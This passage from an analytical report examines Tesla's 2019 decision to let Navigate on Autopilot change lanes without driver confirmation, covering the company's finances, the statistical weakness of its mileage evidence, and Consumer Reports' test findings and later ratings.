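Tesla gave little evidence that drivers preferred lane changes without confirmation. It wrote that it had heard "overwhelmingly" from early-access drivers that they liked using the feature on road trips and commutes. But it published no survey and didn't say how many of these drivers had compared the two modes and chosen the one without confirmation. These drivers were volunteers, so they may have liked the feature more than a typical owner would.

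Safety only partly explains why Tesla removed the confirmation. "Comparable" means that Tesla saw no loss of safety in dropping it, but the company did not claim that the change would prevent crashes. The benefit it offered was convenience, which it called a "more seamless" experience. If Tesla was wrong about safety, drivers and other road users were taking a risk so that drivers could tap a lever less often.

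### Losses and Autopilot sales

Tesla removed the confirmation requirement at a difficult time. For the last quarter of 2018, it had reported a net profit of $139 million and cash of $3.7 billion, and it hoped for a very small profit in the next quarter. Instead, it lost $702 million in the first quarter of 2019, as Tesla (2019) reported on 24 April. Cash fell to $2.2 billion, mostly because Tesla had repaid $920 million of convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for shares.

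Autopilot had little to do with the loss. Tesla was shipping the Model 3 to Europe and China for the first time, and ten days before the end of the quarter it had delivered only half of the quarter's cars. Deliveries of the Model S and Model X fell to 12,100, from about 25,000 in a usual quarter. One-off charges, including the cost of price changes on those two models, came to $188 million.

But Autopilot was one of the things Tesla could sell more of. In the same update, Tesla told shareholders that a growing share of buyers were choosing its Autopilot options "as this suite of features improves". It also wrote that its target for gross margin, the part of the sale price left after the cost of making the car, depended partly on how many buyers chose options. This is the clearest documented link between new Autopilot features and sales, but Tesla gave no figures for it. The quarter also ended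 on 31 March, three days before the general release, so any rise in sales that quarter came while almost every driver still had to confirm lane changes.

The new option could have brought Tesla useful but modest revenue. Tesla expected to deliver 90,000 to 100,000 cars in the second quarter. If an extra tenth of those buyers had chosen a package at the 2016 price of $5,000, Tesla would have taken in nearly $50 million more, about 7 percent of the first-quarter loss. This is only an illustration, because it is unknown how many extra buyers the option attracted.

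Tesla was also changing its prices. In 2016, buyers paid $5,000 for Enhanced Autopilot and another $3,000 for Full Self-Driving Capability. Tesla cut the price of Full Self-Driving in 2019. After the September 2019 software update, it charged $6,000 for Full Self-Driving, according to *Tesla's Incremental Approach Paves the Long Road to Autonomy*, an article by the investment firm Deepwater. Buyers in 2016 had to pay for Enhanced Autopilot first, so the $3,000 and $6,000 prices may not cover the same functions. They therefore don't show how much Tesla could charge for lane changes without confirmation.

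### Revenue held back until features shipped

Tesla also had an accounting reason to release features. When a customer pays for software that isn't ready, the company receives the cash immediately but can't yet count all of it as revenue. It records the part for the missing features as deferred revenue, a liability, and moves that part into revenue when it delivers them. The release brings in no new cash from that customer, but it improves the reported results for the quarter.

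When Tesla released Smart Summon, the other feature that Electrek had listed as missing, in September 2019, it recognised $30 million of deferred revenue. Fortune (2019) counted this among the reasons for that quarter's unexpectedly good result. Tesla had yet to recognise nearly $500 million of deferred revenue tied to Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, according to its *TSLA Update Letter 2019 3Q* (2019). The company expected to do so gradually, and repeated on its *Q3 2019 Earnings Call* (2019) that it would recognise more as it shipped new features.

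It is not established whether lane changes without confirmation released any of this money. For the quarter in which Navigate on Autopilot first appeared, Tesla attributed the growth in its car revenue mainly to Model 3 deliveries and mentioned no deferred Autopilot revenue. Any effect from the April 2019 update would have come in the second quarter of that year. Tesla might have treated the new option as delivering something it still owed. It might equally have decided that it had already delivered the feature in October 2018 and that a new setting didn't affect its accounts. The $30 million from Smart Summon shows that the incentive existed, but it can't be used as an estimate for this feature.

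### Autonomy Investor Day

On 3 April 2019, the day it began the general release, Tesla also announced an Autonomy Investor Day at its headquarters in Palo Alto. The event, planned for 19 April, would include presentations on Tesla's self-driving technology and test drives of Autopilot software, including features still in development (Tesla, 2019). Musk, vice president of engineering Stuart Bowers and two other executives would speak.

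By 24 April, after the event, Tesla was telling shareholders that it expected to make its cars fully autonomous through software updates, subject to regulatory approval, and that owners could then earn money by adding their cars to a Tesla ride-hailing network. Removing the driver's confirmation from lane changes was an obvious step toward that goal. Tesla had already made the step look smaller in its previous shareholder letter, where it said Navigate on Autopilot let the car change lanes and interchanges but didn't mention that the driver had to confirm.

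Tesla then raised money from investors. Its *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2019) lists a public share offering in May and shows $4.95 billion in cash at the end of June, more than twice the March figure.

The dates are only circumstantial evidence that Tesla removed the confirmation for financial reasons. Tesla had just lost $702 million and would soon sell shares, and it released the update on the same day that it invited investors to see its autonomous technology. But the announcement of that event mentions neither lane changes nor the confirmation, and Tesla's public statements don't connect the update with the loss or the share sale.

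The order of events also makes it less likely that the loss was the original motive. Tesla advertised lane changes without driver input in 2016 and announced the option to waive confirmation in October 2018, during a profitable quarter. Musk still expected a small profit for the quarter when he promised the update within weeks in January 2019. The update took about two months. Financial pressure could have affected the release date, or how much testing Tesla considered enough, but Tesla had decided to remove the requirement before the unprofitable quarter began.

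The evidence better supports a broader commercial motive. On the January call, Gene Munster, an analyst at Loup Ventures, asked how important autonomous driving was to Tesla in the long run. Musk replied that the company's purpose was essentially sustainable energy and autonomy. He expected autonomy to save millions of lives and give people back the time they spent driving. Tesla wanted to sell a car that needed less from its driver, and requiring confirmation conflicted with that goal regardless of the company's finances.

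Musk also told Munster that Tesla had about 300,000 camera-equipped cars on the road. He said the cars uploaded data, including video clips when drivers intervened, and that customers trained the system every time they drove. Letting the cars start their own lane changes would give Tesla examples of drivers stopping them. That could have been another reason for the change, but Musk didn't give it as one, and Tesla could already learn something from the suggestions that drivers ignored.

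## Did Tesla's figures show that lane changes without confirmation were safe?

Tesla supported the April 2019 release with totals of miles and lane changes, but it published no crash count. Drivers had confirmation on for nearly all of those miles. They had driven about half a million miles with it off, too few to show that the new option was as safe as the old one, even if nobody crashed.

### The published figures

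When Tesla introduced the version with confirmation in October 2018, Musk tweeted that the company would offer the option to turn confirmation off once safety looked good after 10 million miles or so, according to New Atlas' *Tesla rolls out Autopilot update for highway travel*. He didn't define what would count as good. In its launch post, which Electrek reprinted, Tesla also mentioned "tens of millions of miles" that owners had already driven to help validate the feature. But these were miles since version 9, which most owners had received without Navigate on Autopilot, so the feature can't have been controlling the car for most of those miles.

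Tesla reported 66 million miles in April 2019, over six times the 10 million Musk had asked for. The fleet had probably passed 10 million by the end of 2018, so Tesla waited longer than his condition required. Some reports inflated the figure. For example, SlashGear's *Tesla Navigate On Autopilot Update Brings Three New Features* gives it as "more than 600 million miles".

Tesla described the 9 million suggested lane changes over that distance as "successfully executed", but didn't explain the phrase. It could mean that the car reached the next lane without the driver taking over, or only that nobody crashed.

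Tesla wrote that people had driven "more than half a million miles" with the confirmation off, through its internal testing and the Early Access Program. This is the smallest of Tesla's figures but the most relevant to the new option. Tesla didn't say how many of these miles came from its own testers, who presumably knew the software's weaknesses better than a customer would.

Later in April, at Autonomy Investor Day, Stuart Bowers said Tesla was seeing over 100,000 automated lane changes a day on highways, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes*. He was describing the version without confirmation, but his total may have included lane changes that drivers had confirmed. The earlier 9 million confirmed lane changes had already averaged about 57,000 a day.

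### Drivers had already filtered the lane changes

At least 99 percent of the 9 million lane changes probably happened only after a driver approved them. If a driver saw a car coming and refused the suggestion, the lane change didn't happen and wasn't counted. The 9 million successes therefore measure the driver and the car together, and Tesla didn't publish how many suggestions drivers refused.

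This can hide many of the software's mistakes, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the cars suggest 10 million lane changes, and in 10,000 cases the software misjudges the gap as clear. Drivers notice and refuse 9,900 of these. They also refuse about a million harmless suggestions because they don't feel like passing. The cars then complete about 9 million lane changes, of which 100 are dangerous, and most of those end without a crash because another driver brakes.

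Without confirmation, the same software would start all 10,000 dangerous lane changes. If drivers cancelled nine out of ten, 1,000 would still go ahead, ten times as many as with confirmation. Drivers might do better or worse than that, but we can't tell which from the 9 million successes, because they include none of the bad suggestions that drivers refused.

Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) described the general problem a month before Tesla's release, in *The Human Filter Pitfall for autonomous system safety*. People keep systems out of situations they handle badly, so the operating history contains few failures. Their hypothetical example is an automatic emergency brake that works poorly on tight curves. If drivers habitually slow down there, years of data may never reveal the fault, and a self-driving car that relies on the same brake could then encounter it.

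The suggestions that drivers refused would have been useful data, although a refusal alone doesn't mean the suggestion was dangerous. Tesla would have needed to check what happened next, for example whether another car drove through the gap a few seconds later, and its cars had cameras facing that way.

This objection is weaker for the half a million miles driven without confirmation. Drivers could still cancel a lane change, so they still affected the results, but customers would have the same control. Those miles are therefore relevant evidence, but there are very few of them and their drivers weren't typical.

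The April release also changed the software. Inverse's *Tesla Autopilot* reports that Musk said the release was "not just a settings change" and included an upgraded neural network, the part of the software that interprets the camera images. The upgrade may well have improved the lane changes, but it means that much of the 66 million miles was driven with software that customers would no longer be using.

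### What half a million miles can rule out

Tesla didn't say how many lane changes the cars made in the half a million miles. At the earlier average of one every 7.3 miles, they would have made roughly 68,000. The real number may be higher, since the cars no longer had to wait for drivers to confirm.

Tesla also didn't say whether anyone crashed. If nobody did, 500,000 miles would be enough to rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only crash rates above about 6 per million miles. This estimate uses what statisticians call the rule of three. If *p* is the chance of a crash in any one mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a crash is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This falls to 5 percent when *pn* is about 3, so *n* miles without a crash rule out rates above about 3/*n* per mile.

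That limit is high compared with the crash rate of US drivers. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, gives a rate of 1.9 reported crashes per million miles, or 3.8 with an estimate of unreported crashes included. The reported rate has stayed fairly steady. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2023* lists 6.1 million police-reported crashes, which is about two per million miles if Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year. A system that crashed twice as often as the 1.9 average would still have a 15 percent chance of driving half a million miles without a crash.

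The comparison also favors Tesla because the US averages include city streets, where crashes are more common, and cover all types of crashes, most of which don't involve a lane change. The United States had an estimated 539,000 two-vehicle lane-change crashes in 1999, counting merges, turns and drifting out of a lane. That is about 0.2 per million miles, or one-thirtieth of the limit.

Tesla has since published a rate per lane change, which makes a better benchmark. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of safety data prepared for European regulators, covers 106 million lane changes that people made by hand on North American highways in October and November 2025. These involved 528 minor collisions, about one for every 200,000 lane changes. At that rate, 68,000 lane changes would produce no collisions 71 percent of the time. Even a system with five times that collision rate would have an 18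 percent chance of producing none. These cars are newer than the ones in the 2019 test, so the benchmark is only approximate.

To show with 95 percent confidence that it matched this manual rate, Tesla would have needed about 600,000 lane changes without a collision. That is around 4.4 million miles of driving, nearly nine times the mileage it had.

At 100,000 a day, customers would make that many lane changes in six days. A record of no accidents at that volume would therefore have been meaningful evidence soon after the release, provided that the lane changes were unconfirmed and Tesla could detect the crashes. It could miss some. Under the definition in the European data, even a minor collision has to change the car's speed by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds, which a light sideswipe may not do. And if a Tesla cuts in and another car swerves into a barrier, the Tesla may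 not register a collision at all.

### The mileage needed to compare crashes and deaths

Kalra and Paddock calculated how far cars would have to drive to support different safety claims. Their results, all at 95 percent confidence, use the number of events per 100 million miles for human drivers:

| Claim | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
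| The measured rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% better than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row is also based on an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. Kalra and Paddock chose benchmarks for fully autonomous cars, but wrote that the same methods work for other kinds of automation with adjusted benchmarks.

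Half a million miles is less than every number in the table. That distance is too short to show anything useful about deaths, since US drivers would average about 0.005 deaths over it.

Michael Hiltzik used the RAND report against Tesla in May 2019, in the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's new Autopilot feature is dumber than human drivers*. He cited 5 billion miles as the distance needed to show a 20 percent reduction in deaths, and concluded that 66 million miles "proves nothing". The 5 billion figure is low, since it gives only an even chance of detecting a real improvement. But Hiltzik's conclusion goes too far, because 66 million miles is just about enough to detect a 20 percent improvement over the average driver in reported crashes. If Tesla had published its crashes over that distance and a fair highway benchmark, people could have judged the version with confirmation reasonably well, but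 not the version without it.

Tesla's claim that the two versions were comparable was also more modest than the one Hiltzik tested. Kalra and Paddock mention a suitable method, a non-inferiority test, which checks whether one option is worse than another by no more than a small margin chosen in advance. If Tesla had chosen a margin of 20 percent and the usual crash rate was 1.9 per million miles, Kalra and Paddock's formula implies that Tesla would have needed about 80 million miles without confirmation, even if it already knew the crash rate with confirmation exactly. A larger margin would require fewer miles, but "comparable" would then allow a larger increase in crashes.

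Musk wanted far more data before removing other restrictions. The car still checked for hands on the wheel before an unconfirmed lane change. In a tweet quoted by X Auto World, he described this as a precaution until Tesla had "a few billion miles/km of real-world lane changes" with reliability much better than a human's. That is several thousand times the distance Tesla had tested without confirmation. In January 2026 he raised the requirement for unsupervised driving from 6 billion miles to about 10 billion, Electrek reported. Removing the driver is a much bigger step than removing a lever press and should meet a higher standard, but Tesla never explained why half a million miles was enough to remove the lever press.

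### Takeovers as evidence

The best argument for Tesla is that it was also reviewing driver takeovers, which happen much more often than crashes and so can reveal a problem much sooner.

About 96 events are enough to measure a rate to within 20 percent, by Kalra and Paddock's formula. Half a million miles would therefore be enough to measure the rate of anything that happens at least once every 5,000 miles or so. If drivers took over once every 50 miles, Tesla would have had 10,000 cases to study.

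Near-crashes are also far more common than crashes during lane changes. NHTSA describes a study that followed drivers on their daily commutes around Washington, DC, for about a year each. It identified 132 near-crashes and 3 crashes during lane changes, so a company that looked only at crashes would have had very little data to learn from.

Tesla could find similar takeover rates in both versions even if drivers without confirmation were using the turn signal to stop many more bad lane changes. When confirmation is on, a driver can ignore a bad suggestion, which isn't a takeover. When it's off, the driver may cancel the same lane change with the turn signal, which isn't necessarily a takeover either because the car keeps steering. Only a driver who brakes or turns the wheel has clearly taken over.

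A low takeover rate may mean that the car rarely makes mistakes, or that drivers have stopped noticing them. The most worrying failures, in which a driver should have taken over and didn't, don't count as takeovers. If another car braked in time to avoid a crash, the people in the Tesla may not have known that anything had gone wrong.

For takeover data to support Tesla's claim, it would have had to include at least:

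- the number of takeovers, cancellations and refused suggestions in each version, along with the miles and lane changes in which they occurred;
- the reason for each one, so that a driver avoiding a collision isn't counted with a driver who simply preferred the other lane;
- what would probably have happened if the driver had done nothing;
- near misses in which the driver did nothing, such as cases where a car behind had to brake hard;
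- results for similar drivers on similar roads, using the same software in both versions.

Other developers had already done some of this. Kalra and Paddock, citing Google's 2015 report on its self-driving tests, describe how companies with trained test drivers studied each intervention to work out whether the car would have crashed without it. Near misses without a takeover are harder to find. Tesla could have searched its camera recordings for them, but if the car failed to detect a fast vehicle approaching from behind, an automatic search might miss it too. Consumer Reports soon complained about how the feature dealt with such vehicles.

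The last item on the list would have been fairly easy for Tesla. Confirmation was a software setting, so Tesla could have turned it on and off at random for willing testers and compared the same people with and without it. If Tesla ran such a test, it didn't publish the results.

### Tesla's lane-change data from 2025

The European data come much closer to what was missing in 2019. They cover Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's later and broader product, which also starts its own lane changes. For each lane change, Tesla reports collisions, forward collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, and it gives the same figures for people driving by hand:

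| North American highways, October–November 2025 | Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Manual driving |
|---|---|---|
| Lane changes | 163 million | 106 million |
| Minor collisions | 8 | 528 |
| Collision warnings per 10,000 lane changes | 0.77 | 30.55 |
| Emergency braking per 10,000 lane changes | 0.08 | 0.47 |

Tesla also reports no major collisions (those in which an airbag or similar device deployed) during the system's highway lane changes. The gap is too large to be due to chance. These are good results for supervised lane changes that the car starts itself, and much better evidence than anything Tesla offered in 2019.

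Still, the two columns aren't directly comparable. Tesla warns that its fleet data don't control for traffic, weather or time of day, and that drivers may choose to use the system in easier conditions. People driving by hand sometimes change lanes suddenly to avoid hitting something ahead, so their total includes emergencies that began before the lane change. Tesla also attributes the low collision rates partly to drivers who take over when necessary, so the 8 collisions, like the 9 million successes in 2019, depended on both the driver and the car.

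These data can't answer the original question either, because they compare a newer system with manual driving, not the same system with and without confirmation. The newer system might have had fewer than 8 collisions if drivers had approved each lane change, or it might have had just as many.

### "When used properly"

Tesla claimed that the two versions were comparably safe when used properly, but it didn't define proper use. Tesla presumably meant supervising the car as the manual instructs. A driver who always does this will catch most of the car's mistakes in either version, so the two should be about equally safe almost regardless of how good the software is.

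But removing the confirmation might change how many people use the feature properly. If attentive drivers are equally safe in both versions, but drivers check their mirrors less often when they don't have to approve lane changes, the version without confirmation would cause more crashes. Tesla's statement about proper use would still be true. Doctors make a similar distinction with contraceptives, which fail much less often in perfect use than in typical use. Someone deciding whether to allow a product on public roads needs to know how safe it is in typical use.

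Tesla could measure at least part of this. In its 2025 data, 2.16 percent of highway lane changes by Full Self-Driving (Supervised) came within seven seconds after the car warned the driver to pay attention or hold the wheel. Tesla reasonably presents this figure as a sign of how attentive drivers are, but it amounts to about 4.8 million lane changes in two months. Tesla published no such figure in 2019 for either version of Navigate on Autopilot.

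Tesla's later argument to European regulators also undermines the qualifier. Tesla wrote that it would be a mistake to judge the system only by how well it performs manoeuvres, because safety also depends on driver monitoring, warnings and education. If so, the results should include drivers who don't pay attention, since those measures exist largely because of them.

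## What did Consumer Reports test, and what did it find?

Consumer Reports drove Navigate on Autopilot on public highways in November 2018, when drivers still had to confirm each lane change, and again in May 2019 with the confirmation turned off. The first version impressed the testers, but its behavior in heavy traffic worried them. They found that the version without confirmation often cut in front of faster cars, and that supervising it was harder than changing lanes by hand. Consumer Reports published no counts or crash rates. It judged how well the car chose and made its lane changes, which can't be determined from Tesla's totals.

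### The November 2018 test

Consumer Reports downloaded the first release to its own Model S and drove the car near its test centre in Colchester, Connecticut. The testers thought the technology offered a glimpse of what vehicle autonomy might become. Jake Fisher, who ran the auto testing, said it worked best "in easy situations with minimal traffic" and drove less well than the testers as traffic increased.

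Two of the faults they described came up again in 2019. The car sometimes suggested a lane change while a faster vehicle was approaching alongside, so a driver who agreed would have cut that vehicle off. After passing another vehicle, it tended to stay in the left lane until the driver intervened. Tesla was planning an update that would use the three rear-facing cameras to detect fast-approaching objects, and said it would do this better than the average driver.

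During testing on a congested highway, the car also suggested passing a slower truck not far from its exit. Traffic was too heavy for it to finish the pass, so it slowed considerably, dropped back behind the truck and held up the cars behind it. Tesla told Consumer Reports that the software considered the speed and density of traffic in the next lane and the time left before the exit. In unlikely cases, the car might slow to a complete stop.

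Requiring the driver's approval to start the pass didn't prevent this, because confirmation only helps when the driver recognises that the suggestion is bad. A tester may agree to a poor suggestion just to see what happens, but an ordinary driver might also agree because the truck is slow and the exit still seems far away.

### The May 2019 findings

Several testers drove a Model 3 on highways across Connecticut after the April update, according to the Associated Press article *Consumer Reports: Tesla automated lane changes are risky*. Business Insider reported that the testers often had to cancel lane changes that they thought were unsafe.

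The most serious fault involved fast vehicles approaching from behind. Slashdot's *Tesla's New Automatic Lane-Changing Is Much Worse Than a Human Driver* quotes Fisher as saying that the car would often cut off a much faster vehicle because it didn't seem to sense the other vehicle "until it's relatively close". The testers concluded that the rear cameras were worse at detecting these vehicles than the average driver, the opposite of what Tesla had claimed.

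The car depended on those cameras because its radar faced forward and its ultrasonic sensors reached only about 30 feet. If a Tesla is doing 65 mph and a car in the next lane is approaching from behind at 85 mph, that car gains 29 feet every second, or about 175 feet during a six-second lane change. The Tesla therefore has to detect the car from well over 175 feet away and estimate its speed. Estimating speed is difficult because a distant car grows only slowly in a camera image.

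The testers couldn't tell from the driver's seat whether the cameras or the software was at fault. Shiv Patel, an analyst at ABI Research, thought that Tesla was ahead of other carmakers in autonomous driving but that its cars' hardware lacked computing power, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla’s Autopilot Slammed by Consumer Reports* (2019).

Fisher also said the car didn't appear to react to brake lights or turn signals. This too is an inference from behaviour, since the software might have recognised the lights without acting on them. Either way, the car lost useful warning time. Half a second after a vehicle starts braking moderately, at about 0.3 g, it has slowed by only 3 mph and the gap behind it has shrunk by about a foot. A system that measures only distance and speed has little evidence of braking at that point, but the brake lights have been on for the whole half second. A turn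 signal can give even more notice, because it may come on before the other car starts to move over.

In heavy traffic the Tesla was reluctant to merge, and when it did, it often braked immediately to make space behind the vehicle in front. Fisher called this a rude surprise for the driver it had just cut off. Consumer Reports didn't explain the cause, but adaptive cruise control would produce this behaviour if it restored its normal following distance too quickly. At 60 mph, a two-second following distance is 176 feet. A Tesla that moves into the middle of a 200-foot gap has only about 90 feet in front of it and 90 feet behind. It has to slow down to restore the two-second distance, with another car one second behind it. A considerate driver would let the gap grow gradually.

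The last two findings were about lane discipline. Several testers saw the car start to pass on the right on a divided highway with two lanes in each direction, according to GearBrain. It also failed to return to the right lane after passing on the left. A preference for speed could explain both. If a slow driver is in the left lane, the right lane may be faster, and after the Tesla passes someone on the left, it gains no speed by moving back. Tesla had designed the car to suggest leaving the left lane when it wasn't passing, so either that function worked poorly or it waited much longer than the testers thought reasonable.

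### Connecticut's rules on passing

Consumer Reports said several law enforcement representatives, whom it didn't name, had told it that some of these passes broke state law. The Associated Press mentions one Connecticut official, who said passing on the right was improper and could result in a ticket.

*Section 14-233* of the Connecticut General Statutes (2019) allows a driver to pass on the right only if it is safe and one of these conditions applies:

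- the vehicle ahead is turning left or has signalled that it will;
- lines of vehicles in the adjoining lanes have stopped or slowed down;
- the road is a one-way street wide enough for two or more lines of vehicles;
- the road is a limited-access highway with at least three lanes in that direction.

The testers saw these passes on highways with only two lanes in each direction, which don't meet the last condition. That three-lane condition would serve no purpose if each half of a divided highway counted as a one-way street. Some of the passes may have been legal under the exception for slowed traffic, but Consumer Reports didn't describe the traffic around each one. The rule still has the same wording in *Connecticut Statutes* (2026).

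The rule about returning to the right lane was less clear in 2019. *Section 14-232* of the Connecticut General Statutes (2019) required drivers to pass on the left and not move back until they were safely clear of the other vehicle, so a short delay before returning was correct. Christine Cohen, the state senator who sponsored a stricter law, told Connecticut Public (2025) that state law also required drivers to drive in the right-hand lane but didn't specifically mention staying in the left lane.

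The new provisions apply to all multi-lane limited-access highways from 1 October 2026 and carry a possible $88 fine, according to Greenwich Free Press' *CT Dept of Transportation Launches Campaign*. CTDOT, the state's transportation department, tells drivers to move back to the right as soon as it is safe after passing. The provisions would make it easier to ticket the driver of a Tesla that stayed in the left lane as the testers described.

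These lane-discipline faults were probably less dangerous than cutting off fast cars. Connecticut allows passing on the right on a three-lane highway, so the manoeuvre isn't always unsafe. But drivers expect others to follow the local rules, and a car that stays in the left lane encourages people behind it to pass on the right.

### Why Fisher thought monitoring was harder

"Monitoring the system is much harder than just changing lanes yourself," Fisher said. GearBrain reported that he compared it to supervising a child driving for the first time.

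Drivers who change lanes themselves check the gap and choose when to move. When supervising the car, they still have to check the gap, but they must also work out what the car is about to do and whether it has detected the danger. If they wait to find out, they may have only a second or two to stop it. Cancelling early may prevent many lane changes that would have been fine, in which case the feature saves them little effort.

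The faults the testers reported would have made this worse. A driver who knows that the car may overlook fast traffic has to watch the mirrors for much of the journey, because the car can begin a lane change at any time. SlashGear also pointed out that the driver only had to enable automatic lane changes once. The Los Angeles Times contrasted the more stressful driving that Consumer Reports described with Tesla's promise of a "more relaxing, enjoyable and fun" experience.

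Willems (2019), in *Consumer Reports Slams Tesla's Navigate on Autopilot Update*, praised blind-spot monitoring, which warns about a vehicle the driver may have missed. With this technology, the driver decides when to change lanes and the system catches mistakes. Fisher complained that Tesla had reversed these roles.

His judgement came from experienced testers, and nobody measured their workload. They were looking for faults, which takes more effort than ordinary driving. An owner who has learned where the car performs well may find it easier to monitor, or may monitor it less.

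### How far the evidence supports "far less competent"

Consumer Reports concluded that the feature was "far less competent than a human driver". It did not say how many miles its testers drove or whether the faults occurred on every lane change or only in certain situations, as Digital Trends noted. The strongest evidence of how frequently the faults occurred is the testers' repeated use of the word "often".

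Even a small test can detect a common fault. Suppose the testers watched 200 lane changes and had to stop 10 of them because of another vehicle. The true rate would very likely be between about 2 and 9 percent, which is far too high for a driver to trust the car. The testers would learn almost nothing about crashes from 200 lane changes, though, because even people driving Teslas by hand have a minor collision only about once in 200,000 lane changes.

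It's also unclear what kind of human driver Consumer Reports was comparing the car with. In 2018 its testers compared the car with themselves, and in 2019 they wrote that it changed lanes in ways a safe human driver wouldn't. Both are higher standards than the average driver, who sometimes cuts people off and passes on the right too. Consumer Reports had no control group of average drivers. It could have had ordinary people drive the same route in similar traffic, then asked reviewers to rate videos of the lane changes without knowing whether a person or the car had made them.

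The test therefore supports the narrower claim that the car often changed lanes in ways a careful driver would not. I give this considerable weight because several people saw similar faults, and two of those faults had appeared in a different Tesla model six months earlier.

The test also didn't measure the effect of removing the confirmation, since the testers didn't drive the same route using the same software with the confirmation turned on. But it did show that the software still attempted lane changes that a driver should refuse. In January 2019 Musk had said Tesla was keeping the confirmation to take care of strange corner cases, but a fast car approaching in the left lane is an ordinary part of highway driving.

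David Friedman, the organisation's vice president of advocacy and a former acting head of NHTSA, said carmakers should have to give the public "validated evidence" that such systems are safe before selling them. He wanted that evidence backed by rigorous simulations, track tests and the use of trained safety drivers on real roads.

Tests could have settled the dispute about the rear cameras fairly cheaply. Tesla could have driven cars up behind a Model 3 on a test track at different speeds and published the distance at which the Model 3 would no longer change lanes. Simulations could have repeated the situation thousands of times in different traffic, and trained drivers could then have checked the results on highways. Consumer Reports could also have run the track test, and a measured detection distance would have strengthened its criticism.

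### Tesla's reply and the clarification

BGR reported that Tesla referred Consumer Reports to its April announcement, including its claim that the two versions were comparably safe when drivers used them properly. Tesla told the Associated Press that drivers using the feature properly had travelled millions of miles and safely made millions of automated lane changes. It also said that drivers had to choose the setting and that the car warned them to stay in control. Tesla told CNN (2019) that future updates would improve performance.

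Tesla didn't address the specific findings in any of these replies. It didn't say that its cameras detected fast cars earlier than the testers thought, or explain the passes on the right. Its mileage figures can't show whether the findings are right, because they measure the driver and the car together. Tesla's point about responsibility is correct but doesn't contradict Consumer Reports, whose testers did intervene and complained about how often they had to.

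On 23 May 2019, the day after the review appeared, Fisher said on Twitter that the review covered only the new option to turn off lane-change confirmation and alerts, not Navigate on Autopilot as a whole. He agreed that several headlines were inaccurate and said he still considered Tesla's system more capable than its competitors, according to Teslarati's *Consumer Reports’ points against Tesla’s Navigate on Autopilot were misunderstood*, an article that defends Tesla.

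Fisher's clarification matters because the testers had turned off the alerts as well as the confirmation. A driver who kept the chime or the vibrating steering wheel would have had a better chance of noticing a bad lane change. The alerts wouldn't have improved the car's choices, but they might have made supervision less tiring. This test can't separate the effect of turning off the alerts from the effect of turning off the confirmation.

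Consumer Reports was partly responsible for the misleading headlines. The title of its statement specified automatic lane changes, but the statement quoted Friedman as saying that Navigate on Autopilot "overpromises and under-delivers, with lives on the line", without limiting the criticism to that setting. Fisher then appeared on CNBC. InsideEVs' *Consumer Reports On Tesla Autopilot* complained that the conversation soon turned to Tesla's reliability and included little discussion of the clarification.

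### Reviewers and owners who liked it better

A reviewer at Electrek had driven several hundred miles with Navigate on Autopilot and rarely had to intervene. He agreed with many of the criticisms but rejected the conclusion that the feature was a safety risk, because drivers were supposed to supervise it. He thought it reduced his workload, and it had twice kept him from missing an exit.

He most often intervened to return to the right lane sooner after passing, because he thought the car was too cautious and waited until it was far ahead of the vehicle it had passed. This would explain at least some of the time the Consumer Reports cars spent in the left lane. He also mentioned in passing "clear bugs like suggesting a lane change into oncoming traffic". With confirmation off, the driver would have to stop the car from acting on such a suggestion.

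Electrek's reviewer and Fisher seem to have seen similar behaviour but disagreed about what to expect from a driver-assistance system. The reviewer asked whether an attentive driver would be safe, while Fisher asked whether the feature helped that driver. Both can be right, because a feature may be safe if the driver watches it closely and still not be worth that effort.

Engadget (2019) was less critical than Consumer Reports, writing that it had found the feature "has its quirks". According to Consumer Watchdog, a consumer advocacy group, CNET's reviewers liked a prototype that required the driver's approval for lane changes but were warier once drivers could turn that requirement off.

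Owners also disagreed in the comments below the Slashdot extract. One Model 3 owner wrote that Autopilot had improved in six months from marginal to driving hundreds of miles without interference. Another commenter thought most owners left the unconfirmed setting off because they didn't fully trust the car. Neither comment is reliable evidence about owners in general, and the Model 3 owner didn't say whether they were confirming lane changes. If the second commenter is right, many of the favourable accounts of the feature came from people using the safer setting.

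### Later tests and ratings

Consumer Reports returned to Navigate on Autopilot in September 2020, when it evaluated all the features Tesla sold as Full Self-Driving Capability. It used Teslas it had already bought for its regular tests and called the overall results mixed. Pixel Envy's *Consumer Reports Reviews Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving Capability’* quotes Consumer Reports as calling Navigate on Autopilot's performance "inconsistent". Consumer Reports also warned owners not to count on the package to make driving safer or easier. That warning also covered features such as automatic parking and Smart Summon, so it isn't a rating of lane changes alone.

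Consumer Reports' ratings of Autopilot as a whole should be read with the same caution. Claims Journal (2020) reported that in October 2020 a Model Y came "a distant second" among 17 vehicles, behind a Cadillac with General Motors' Super Cruise. By January 2023 Autopilot had fallen to the middle of the ranking, according to Axios' *Ford, GM, Mercedes beat Tesla on driver assistance tech* (2023).

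The most recent Consumer Reports rating of Autopilot appears to be from October 2023. In Consumer Reports' *Ford’s BlueCruise Remains CR’s Top-Rated Active Driving Assistance System*, it came eighth out of 17, with 61 points. The testers used a track and a 50-mile loop of public roads, and rated each system in 40 separate tests:

| October 2023 | Ford BlueCruise | GM Super Cruise | Tesla Autopilot |
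|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 84 | 75 | 61 |
| Capabilities and performance (out of 10) | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Keeping the driver engaged | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Ease of use | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Clear when safe to use | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Unresponsive driver | 6 | 7 | 4 |

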